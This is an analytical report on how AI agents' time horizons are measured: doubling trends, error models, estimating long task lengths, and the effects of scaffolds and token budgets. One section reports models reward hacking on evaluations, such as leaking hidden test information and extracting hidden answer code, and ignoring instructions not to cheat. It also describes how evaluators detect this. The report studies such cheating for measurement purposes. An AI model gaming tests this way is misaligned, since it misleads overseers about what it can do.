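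### Whether the recent pace is a one-off

The best explanation for a single change of pace is reinforcement learning. At first it made up a small share of the computation developers used for a model, so they could increase it far faster than the total. Once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as the total. On this view, horizons grew quickly while developers used up an easy source of improvement, and some forecasters expected the 7-month doubling time to return in 2026 or 2027.

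Epoch AI's results fit this account fairly well. The acceleration came with the reasoning models of 2024, when developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning. It appeared in programming and mathematics, where tasks tend to be verifiable, but not in WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and which recent training has not focused on. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, though, so a change there would have been hard to detect. Models also began using more computation per answer at about the same time, and the two causes can't be separated with this data.

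By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not come, at least on METR's figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides evidence of a newer cause of rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase probably came from AI doing research. That baseline includes the first wave of reasoning models, so their arrival alone can't explain the later speedup.

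Outsiders can't check this finding properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubled pace is measured in ECI points, not in time horizons.

Reinforcement learning and AI labour may both have contributed to the recent speed-up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of it to reinforcement learning having made progress easier, and notes that the more AI labour explains, the less reinforcement learning does. The balance matters for forecasts because gains from expanding reinforcement learning end when the expansion does, while gains from AI labour could grow as the AI improves.

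Even a temporary speed-up in horizon growth would make later milestones arrive earlier. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would be about nine times as long as after two years of doubling every 7 months. If growth then returned to the 7-month pace, every later milestone would still arrive almost two years sooner than on the original trend.

### How small errors limit long tasks

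Doubling the length of task that an agent can complete sounds like a large improvement, but it may only require the agent to make half as many mistakes. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the whole attempt. If the failures are independent, the probability of success is

p = (1 − ε)^n

Setting p to one half and solving for n gives the number of steps in a task that the agent completes half the time:

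n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

The approximation works because ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε when ε is small, and ln(0.5) is about −0.69. An agent that fails 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so an error rate that halves at regular intervals makes the horizon grow exponentially.

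This is Ord's half-life curve with steps in place of minutes. If each step takes a person one minute, GPT-4's 4-minute horizon corresponds to a success rate of about 84% per step, and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to about 99.9%. That increase would be enough to make the horizon 180 times as long.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that agents often fail more because they have trouble stringing many actions together than because they lack the skill for any single step.

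However, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving errors would take roughly 90 times as much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) if nothing else changed. They base this on standard results on how models improve with scale. If that is right, most of the recent growth in horizons must have come from better methods.

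The independence assumption leaves out recovery. A programmer who makes a mistake usually notices a failing test and fixes it, and agents increasingly do the same. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the number of steps becomes about

n ≈ 0.69/(ε(1 − r))

With ε at 1%, an agent that repairs half its errors can complete 138 steps, and one that repairs 90% can complete about 690. As the share of errors repaired, r, approaches 1, the number of steps, n, grows without limit. Steady progress at repairing mistakes could therefore make horizons grow faster than exponentially, even if the agent kept making them at the same rate.

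Errors can also depend on each other in ways that shorten the horizon. An early misunderstanding of the instructions can make all later steps useless, and an agent that has filled its working memory with a wrong theory may keep returning to that theory.

Some failures come from a single step that the agent can't do at all, rather than from accumulated slips, and being more careful with the other steps doesn't help. The large share of tasks that agents either always pass or always fail suggests that this is common. The horizon then grows when a model gains the missing skill, which might happen suddenly and for many tasks at once.

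The rule that halving errors doubles the horizon can hold even when the failure rate isn't constant. If tasks of the same length have very different error rates, the success curve is shallow, like METR's. When all these error rates halve, the agent does as well on tasks of length 2t as it used to do on tasks of length t, so the whole curve moves to the right by one doubling, whatever its shape. The rule no longer holds if error rates fall on some kinds of task but not on others.

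METR's curve does not depend on this or any other mechanism. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form that implies nothing about how a model's reasoning fails. Regular doublings are consistent with steadily falling error rates, but they don't prove that errors are what limits agents.

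### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Whether each doubling is an equal advance depends on how human time relates to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated this relation in October 2026 from METR's data. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that works out the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In simplified form, their model is

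ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b · d

where a is the ability of an AI system, d is the difficulty of a task, and b is a positive number that is the same for all systems. Each task's difficulty is a smooth function of its human time, plus a deviation for its family and another for the task itself. Nguyen and Fithian required only that this function never fall, where METR assumes a straight line.

The result was close to a straight line at both ends and nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, the time a task takes humans is a weak predictor of whether an AI system will succeed. A system with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of every length from seconds to 16 hours.

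The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes contains almost four doublings. The best models moved through it between GPT-4, in 2023, and o1, at the end of 2024. The stretch has little effect on METR's published horizons, so it probably did not create the apparent speed-up of 2024. METR fits a straight line through it, so a small gain in ability there does not produce a huge jump in the published figure. When Nguyen and Fithian put their ability scores on the same scale as METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match.

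METR's chart therefore tracks ability, as item response theory defines it, very well, though the horizons it shows are slightly inaccurate. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which they call entirely empirical.

If all models share a slope β of 0.6, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of any length by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. A 50% chance of success rises to 60%, and a 10% chance rises to 14%. The factor is the same whether the horizon doubles from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16.

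### Whether capability has a natural unit

Equal changes in the odds of passing tests may still be unequal changes in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. If one person scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. On this view, test results can rank models but can't measure how much their capabilities differ.

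Lewis makes the point with two popular charts. ECI has risen in a fairly straight line, which suggests steady progress, while METR's horizons have risen at an increasing rate. Lewis considers them essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. If capability were proportional to hours of horizon, the gain of about 7 hours from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined, about 5 hours. Few people would accept that. If capability is proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, progress has been much steadier, but we can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

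The choice of tasks also helps produce the exponential shape. Lewis describes a horizon as roughly 10 raised to a multiple of the total score on METR's tasks. For example, if a suite had 20 tasks that take 1 to 10 minutes, 20 that take 10 to 100 minutes, and so on, a model that passed about 6 more tasks than its predecessor would have twice the horizon, whatever the predecessor's horizon was. If models gained the same number of passes every few months, the horizon would therefore grow exponentially.

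The argument also applies to the speed-up in 2024, which appears in both horizons and ECI. Lewis argues that the two measures may not confirm each other because they may share a flaw. People design and choose benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of ability than older ones, the same improvement in a model produces a larger gain in score. ECI can correct for this only by assuming that scores on every benchmark rise along a curve of the same shape.

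METR's horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores almost perfectly. The pattern therefore does not depend on using human time as the measure, since item response theory estimates ability mainly from which tasks each system passes. But both series use the same tasks and a logistic curve, so the match can't establish that the unit is a natural one.

A better reply is that an early warning doesn't need a natural unit. People want to know when AI will be able to do certain tasks, such as a month-long research project, and we can describe those tasks directly in hours of human work. A forecast that the horizon will reach a month by a given date can be right even if the doublings along the way weren't equal advances. Such a forecast relies only on the ordering of models, which Lewis largely accepts, and on the trend continuing.

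Fogelson and colleagues give an example of why the choice of scale should depend on its use. One software engineer checks an agent's code every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Another wants the agent to work on the longest task it can manage with a tolerable risk of error. The first engineer will notice less and less difference between new models, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, while the second will keep seeing large gains. Both views are accurate, but the second engineer's concern is closer to that of someone worried about AI that can carry out long projects alone.

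Lewis's objection still applies to claims about the size or acceleration of progress in general, which need equal units. It also applies to the assumption that the trend will continue. The relation between human time and difficulty has already bent once, between 2 and 30 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for it to stay straight beyond the 30 hours that TH1.1 covers. If it flattened again, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from days to months. If it steepened, horizons could stall even while models kept improving at the same rate.

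## Measuring tasks too long to time people on

In the first half of 2026, the best models caught up with the hardest tasks in TH1.1, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. METR could still tell that new models were better than old ones, but not how much better. Measuring them properly requires tasks that take people weeks or months. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive, so METR increasingly has to rely on estimates of how long they take.

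### How TH1.1 ran out of hard tasks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) contrasts METR's suite with MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020 on which the best models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much higher. METR's time horizon estimates, by contrast, keep rising, but their confidence intervals widen because the suite no longer has enough tasks that the models fail.

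Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above the horizon of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two and a half months earlier. The high end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that the apparent acceleration in those months could have been a statistical artifact.

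METR's curve helps explain why the range is so wide. If β is 0.6, a model with a 5.3-hour horizon passes 26% of 30-hour tasks, one with a 12-hour horizon passes 37%, and one with a 66-hour horizon passes 62%. Out of ten such tasks, they would pass about three, four and six. TH1.1 has few tasks longer than 16 hours, so luck with two or three of them can change the result a lot. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

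A month after warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find at least an upper limit on its time horizon. The model passed some tasks that no public model had passed before, and METR could not establish a limit. To set one from tests alone, METR would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to use. METR still judged Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this.

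In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview, and on one task, a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. One optimization task and a developer's own account can support a judgment that a model has improved, but they don't provide a time horizon.

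The TH1.1 chart gained no new models after May, and TH2 did not appear until 20 November. At the 3.6-month doubling time METR reported then, the best horizon would have more than tripled while a measure meant to give early warning was missing.

### Why longer tasks cost more to time

Lee suggests adding tasks that take people 40, 80 and 160 hours, which would keep the measure useful for at least a couple more years at the pace of progress Lee assumed. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

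One attempt is rarely enough, because people often fail. In the data for TH1, they succeeded in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. If n is the number of successful times METR wants, t the length of the task in hours and s the share of attempts that succeed, the expected cost in dollars is

50 · t · n/s

The table shows the cost for four successful times if half of all attempts succeed.

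| Length of task | One attempt | Four successful times |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $400 | $3,200 |
| 40 hours (a working week) | $2,000 | $16,000 |
| 160 hours (a working month) | $8,000 | $64,000 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | $100,000 | $800,000 |

These are minimum figures for a single task, and a suite needs dozens of tasks. The actual figures rise faster than task length because people succeed less often on longer tasks, so s falls as t grows. Yet doubling the length of the longest task keeps the suite useful for only one more doubling of the horizon, which takes 3.6 months at the latest pace.

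Recruiting people is an obstacle, as well as paying them. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. Those who accept might be unusual, for instance because they are between jobs, so their times might not represent the profession.

Timing a person on a year-long task takes a year. If the trend continues, the best model's time horizon would grow tenfold in that year. METR would have to start timing people long before the tasks were needed to test models, and guess which tasks would still be relevant by then.

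METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, which creates a further bias for long tasks. Suppose one person finishes a task in 60 hours, and another would need 200 but gives up after 80. METR records a length of 60 hours, although the second attempt was evidence that the task is longer. People are more likely to give up on a task that takes weeks than on one that takes an afternoon, so this bias probably grows with length. It makes long tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the horizons of the best models.

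Estimates replace timings for the longest tasks, as they already do for 26 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take 8 hours or more. A METR researcher normally makes the estimate, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR has also used the times taken by people checking that a task worked.

### How far off the human times are

METR estimated the errors in its task lengths in a March 2026 note. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. It estimated the typical size of that factor from the spread of times on tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the true length.

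Expert estimates are less accurate than timing people. METR checked them on tasks that had been estimated before anyone was timed completing them. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 20 hours could take 5 hours or 80.

In natural logarithms, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging the logarithms of n people's times, which is what a geometric mean does, reduces the first figure to

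0.78/√n

With four successful times it is 0.39, so about 80% of the resulting lengths would be within 1.6-fold of the true length. A single successful timing is more accurate than an estimate, and a few are far more accurate.

Estimates of how long tasks take people may be less accurate for the tasks that matter most. METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed, but it uses many of them for tasks that nobody has completed, which are probably longer or harder.

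### Why the errors inflate the highest horizons

Errors in estimated task lengths don't cancel out at the top of the scale, even when estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that really take 6 hours and five that take 24, and METR estimates all the lengths. If 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, about 10% are more than four times too high. About four of the 6-hour tasks are then estimated at over 24 hours, as are two or three of the 24-hour tasks. Most of the tasks estimated at over 24 hours are therefore 6-hour tasks, and a model that passes them seems able to do longer tasks than it can.

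METR therefore expects that it has overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Errors in the estimates also lower the 80% horizons of models in general. When a model fails a long task that METR has recorded as short, it looks unreliable at easy work, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on such failures.

As a simple test, METR reduced every task length above 8 hours to 8 hours and recalculated the horizons. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. METR took this as a sign that the high figures were not the result of wildly overestimating the lengths of a few long tasks.

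The test is inconclusive because it doesn't correct errors in recorded task lengths below 8 hours. For example, a 2-hour task that METR has recorded as 6 hours stays at 6. The test also shows how much of the result is extrapolation. When no task is longer than 8 hours, a 10-hour horizon means that the fitted curve reaches 50% success at a length beyond the longest task.

METR's other test, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds extra errors on purpose to see what they do. METR made 200 copies of its data with random errors in the human times, calculated the horizons for each copy, and repeated this for several sizes of error. It then assumed that the horizon grows steadily with the errors:

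h(λ) = h · e^(cλ)

Here h is the published horizon, and λ is the amount of added error, as a multiple of the error variance already in the data. The number c measures how strongly errors affect the model's horizon. Setting λ to −1 removes the existing errors and gives an estimate of what the horizon would be if the human times were perfect.

For Opus 4.6 this came to 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% less than the published figure. That implies a c of about 0.45, so doubling the error variance would raise the horizon by a little over half on average. The increase in individual copies ranged from zero to 150%. METR could not rule out any correction between 0 and 60%. It found little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, because those horizons were far enough from the end of the suite.

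METR also combined this correction with other curves, and with the restriction to private tasks. The results for Opus 4.6 are much lower than 12 hours:

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual curve | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Allowing for rare failures on easy tasks | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Same slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

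Correcting for errors in the task lengths brings the curves' horizon estimates closer together. The curve with a shared slope gave a horizon of just over 8 hours before the correction, which lowers it by only 6%. Errors in the lengths tend to flatten a curve, but the shared slope is probably less affected because it also depends on models that are well within the suite's range.

METR warned against putting much weight on these numbers, but two of the figures for private tasks are slightly below 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. So several defensible changes in the same direction can lower the estimate to the edge of what METR considered plausible.

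### Random errors and shared errors

In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that few people or nobody had completed. This widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. The increase was probably small because independent errors partly cancel, and because the choice of tasks had already made the intervals wide.

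A shared error is more serious, because it affects every task in the same direction. It could arise if METR's contractors were consistently slower or faster than the professionals they represent. ErnestScribbler calculated that a shared error as large as the typical difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is close to METR's own figure for the spread of individual times, which is 0.78 in natural logarithms, or a factor of about 2.2. With a 2.3-fold shift, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could really be 5 hours or 28, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not reveal the error.

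The doubling time is much less sensitive, and the inflation at the top of the scale affects the long trend only modestly. The horizon doubled about 7.5 times between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. Lowering the Opus 4.6 figure by 36% removes about 0.65 of a doubling, or 9% of the total. The same correction would matter much more over a few months, so a sudden jump by the newest model is weak evidence that the pace has changed.

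### TH2 and lengths without full timings

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with TH2, which could place GPT-6 Astra at a level that TH1.1 could not have measured reliably. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, according to Faisal, so TH2 doesn't remove the problem of timing people. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their report that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

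When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, one of the two main ways to estimate its length is to ask an expert, as METR did for much of TH1.1. If estimates for longer tasks are no better than those METR checked in March, they could be off by a factor of four in either direction, so a 40-hour task could be estimated at 10 hours or 160.

A large suite reduces this uncertainty if the errors are independent. With 25 tasks of about the same length, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 0.21, from 1.05 for one task, and the average is usually within about 30% of the truth. But experts may all make the same mistake, such as forgetting how long it takes to find bugs, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce that error.

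The only direct way to find a mistake the experts share is to time people on some of the tasks. Suppose the experts' estimates are half the true length on average. If METR compared each estimate with one person's successful time, the differences would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, combining both kinds of error. METR would then need about 14 tasks to detect the mistake with reasonable confidence. If people were paid $50 an hour and half the attempts failed, this would cost about $56,000 for week-long tasks and $2.8 million for year-long tasks. The year-long tasks would also take at least a year to time.

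The other way is to work out a task's difficulty from AI results. Nguyen and Fithian's model includes a function that converts human time to difficulty. If the pattern of passes and fails reveals how difficult a new task is, inverting this function gives the human time that usually goes with that difficulty.

This method requires no human timing, but it has serious weaknesses for very long tasks. The function f comes from tasks of up to 30 hours, so using it for a 200-hour task means guessing its shape beyond the data. If every model fails a task, the results set no upper limit on its estimated difficulty, and the hardest tasks are the ones whose length METR most needs to know. Where f is nearly flat, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes, a single difficulty value is consistent with a wide range of times.

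The method is also partly circular. A horizon is informative because it compares AI with how long people take, which is independent of AI. If the human times are derived from AI results, a smooth trend in horizons may only reflect the assumed shape of f. The method is better suited to filling gaps between timed tasks than to extending the scale.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside a plot of how difficult tasks are for AI against how long they take people, especially as task suites grow to include longer tasks. The plot could show readers whether the relation bends again, but it would also require reliable human times for the longest tasks.

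Forecasts have the same difficulty. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss extended four growth curves that fit past models about equally well to horizons of one month and 125 years. Better measurements of week-long and month-long tasks could help choose between the curves, but no one can time a person on a 125-year task, because it is longer than any working life.

### What a one-month task is

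A working month is about 160 hours, and a working year about 2,000. METR's scale is therefore easy to extend to months and years, but doing so assumes that long work is the same kind of thing as short work. For a 30-minute bug fix, it's reasonably clear who does it and when it starts and ends. Lee points out that real work is often connected to other tasks and depends on other people, its goals can change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. These complications matter more the longer the work lasts.

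Hours of work can also differ from calendar time. A study that takes a year may involve only a few hundred hours of work, because the researcher spends the rest of the year waiting for results or working on other projects. Twelve people working for a month and one person working for a year both put in about 2,000 hours, but the team has to coordinate, while the single worker has to keep track of everything for a year. An agent could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other, even if both count as one-year tasks.

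METR's definition of a task makes very long tasks harder to measure, because it excludes work that splits easily into independent parts, and people usually complete very large projects by splitting them up. Even when a project's parts depend on each other, a team still shares the work, so nobody knows how long one person would need.

Richard Ngo ended his scale at one year for a related reason. He thinks people can almost always divide up longer projects, and if he is right, a ten-year horizon would mean little more than a one-year horizon. But some long projects may depend on one person understanding the whole, and those are the hardest to time people on.

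A month-long task also takes different amounts of time for someone who already knows the field and someone who must learn it first. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers. At that ratio, a maintainer would finish a contractor's 160-hour task in 9 to 32 hours. The ratio is unlikely to hold for so long a task, because after several weeks the contractor would know the code and work much faster. The size of the difference therefore depends on how much of the task consists of learning.

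METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people take when they succeed, so a task that no person can finish has no length. An expert can still guess, but there is no true time for the guess to approximate. AI results could rank such a task as harder than tasks people can do, but would not give it a meaningful number of hours.

### Comparing agents with people on very long tasks

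People also fail more often as tasks get longer. A person given a year-long research project may have much less than a 50% chance of success, so an agent with a one-year horizon would be better than most people. The essay *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR probably underestimates progress towards human level because it requires the same success rate at every length. The essay proposes comparing agents with people instead.

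The objection is sound if the aim is to find out when AI matches people. It has less force if the aim is to find out when AI can carry out long projects reliably, since an agent that fails most of the time is of limited use even if people fail as often. The proposed measure also has a severe problem, because the figure in the essay's title is more than 800,000 years and no human task is that long.

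Absurd values can easily arise when two shallow curves cross. Suppose METR's formula describes both the agent, with horizon h₁ and slope β₁, and people, with horizon h₂ and slope β₂. The two have the same chance of success at the length t for which

ln t = (β₁ · ln h₁ − β₂ · ln h₂)/(β₁ − β₂)

When the slopes are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the result can be enormous. For example, if the agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, and people have a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.5, the agent does better on every task shorter than about 93,000 hours, or 47 working years. If the slope for people is 0.55 instead, that limit rises to more than 2 million working years. No set of human timings could determine the slopes precisely enough to make such a number meaningful.

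The essay accepts that METR needs better human baselines, but reports that a stronger baseline moves the estimated date of human-level software horizons only from early 2026 to late 2026. The date can change little even when the horizon estimate changes a lot, because a horizon that grows explosively passes very different task lengths at nearly the same time. But the date still depends on both curves keeping their shape far beyond the tasks anyone has timed.

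Evaluators can also judge whether a model can do long work without measuring that work in hours. After testing Mythos 5 in June, METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research and development for frontier projects lasting several weeks. This is closer to what people want to know from a one-month horizon, and it doesn't require every such project to have a definite length. But METR based the judgment on limited evidence, and said that a more confident one would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

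## How cheating and effort change the measured horizon

Even if the human task times were perfectly accurate, a model's measured horizon would still depend on the agent's tools, how much computation the evaluators allow, and which passes they accept. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in the summer of 2026, the horizon was either about 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how the evaluators scored suspicious runs.

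### Three horizons for one model

In June, before the launch, METR (2026) ran Sol on TH1.1 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. On another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

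METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

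The trend isn't enough to determine which figure for Sol is most accurate. If the best horizon doubles every 4.3 months, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February implies about 25 hours by late June. That is more than twice the lowest figure for Sol and about a third of the middle one, and it is within the confidence intervals of both.

### What each scoring rule assumes

The three rules differ in what they assume about the runs in which the model cheated. Suppose that, on tasks of some length, the model passes honestly in a share f of its runs and cheats in a share c. If it had been unable to cheat, it would have passed some fraction q of those runs anyway. Its real success rate is then

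p = f + q · c

Counting runs with cheating as failures sets q to 0, as if the model never cheats on a task it could have done properly. Counting them as successes sets q to 1. Excluding them sets q to f/(1 − c), the model's success rate in its honest runs.

Small differences in the success rate turn into large differences in the horizon because METR's curve is shallow. Suppose ten runs on 20-hour tasks produce three honest passes, four cases of cheating and three honest failures. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope (β) of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 5, 20 and 82 hours.

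Leaving out the runs where a model cheated works only if models cheat as often on tasks they could do as on tasks they couldn't. Models may well cheat mostly when they are stuck, in which case the measured horizon is too high. Excluding these runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five working years.

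The 270-hour figure is the hardest to defend as a measure of the ability to do long tasks. A task's length is the time people need to do it properly, and someone who found the answer in a hidden file might need only minutes. Finding such a file takes skill that matters for AI and computer security, but the task's length doesn't measure that skill.

The best way to find q would be to remove the exploits and run the tasks again. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat, even while mentioning those instructions in their reasoning.

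METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research, and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also places Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. So evaluators can sometimes rule out an extreme level of ability without a usable horizon. But METR's judgment relied partly on the trend, so it can't be used as evidence that the trend continued.

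### How METR finds cheating

METR described its early methods for detecting cheating in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), after catching o3 cheating. On RE-Bench, where scores have no fixed maximum, staff looked for suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in three task families and found far more cheating than the high scores had revealed, because many attempts to cheat had failed. HCAST scores stop at 1, so a successful cheat gets the same score as an honest pass. For those tasks, METR had another AI model read the runs and report suspicious ones. Both methods raised many false alarms.

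METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. This screening matters most for long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's publications, reports that in early 2026 reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

The horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5.4, also depended on this review. According to Smith's AI-generated news item, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, its horizon was 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours when cheating counted as success. If that is right, the choice of rule changed the measured horizon by a factor of a little over two for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by a factor of more than 20 for Sol three months later.

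Any cheating that reviewers miss counts as success, so even the strictest rule can overstate the horizon. Cheating is often easier to spot because the model explains it in its written reasoning. MIRI cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale there, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In the other 28%, reviewers would have to recognize the cheating from the model's actions.

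### The agent's software

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance. Part of it is choosing the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts and then sees the result. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

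Companies put far more work into their own coding agents than METR puts into its scaffolds, so METR's horizons might be too low. In February, METR (2026) tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Neither model did significantly better than with METR's scaffolds. Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%.

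The agents' failures suggest a reason. Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check the work as it goes along, but nobody does that in METR's tests. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more if asked. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

The scaffold matters more in some other tests. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants. Switching scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. On programming tasks, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of no more than 8 points for the same model, although some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens (word fragments that models read and write) per task solved.

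For a model at its 50% horizon and a β of 0.6, a gain of 8 percentage points in success rate on tasks of similar length would multiply the horizon by about 1.7, and a gain of 28 points would multiply it by about 8. The programming result is the better guide to METR's suite and fits METR's comparison. The scaffold therefore probably shifts software horizons by less than one doubling, as long as evaluators choose a reasonable scaffold.

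### The token budget

Evaluators also limit how many tokens an agent may use. METR limited Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens per run in the February comparison. When METR repeated the Claude Code test with a 32 million token limit, the horizon barely changed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a much larger effect for computer security tasks in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A somewhat weaker model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

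The limit matters because longer tasks use more tokens. AISI compared the cheapest successful run on each of 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own with the time people need. The number of tokens rose roughly as

tokens ∝ t^a

where t is the human time and a is between about 0.7 and 1. A fixed limit therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first, and those failures make the horizon look shorter. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

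If a is 1, a token limit 20 times as high lets agents complete tasks 20 times as long. AISI's best horizon rose only sevenfold, so running out of tokens was evidently not the only thing limiting the agents. Extra tokens also bring diminishing returns. In a separate analysis of cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens gains about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million.

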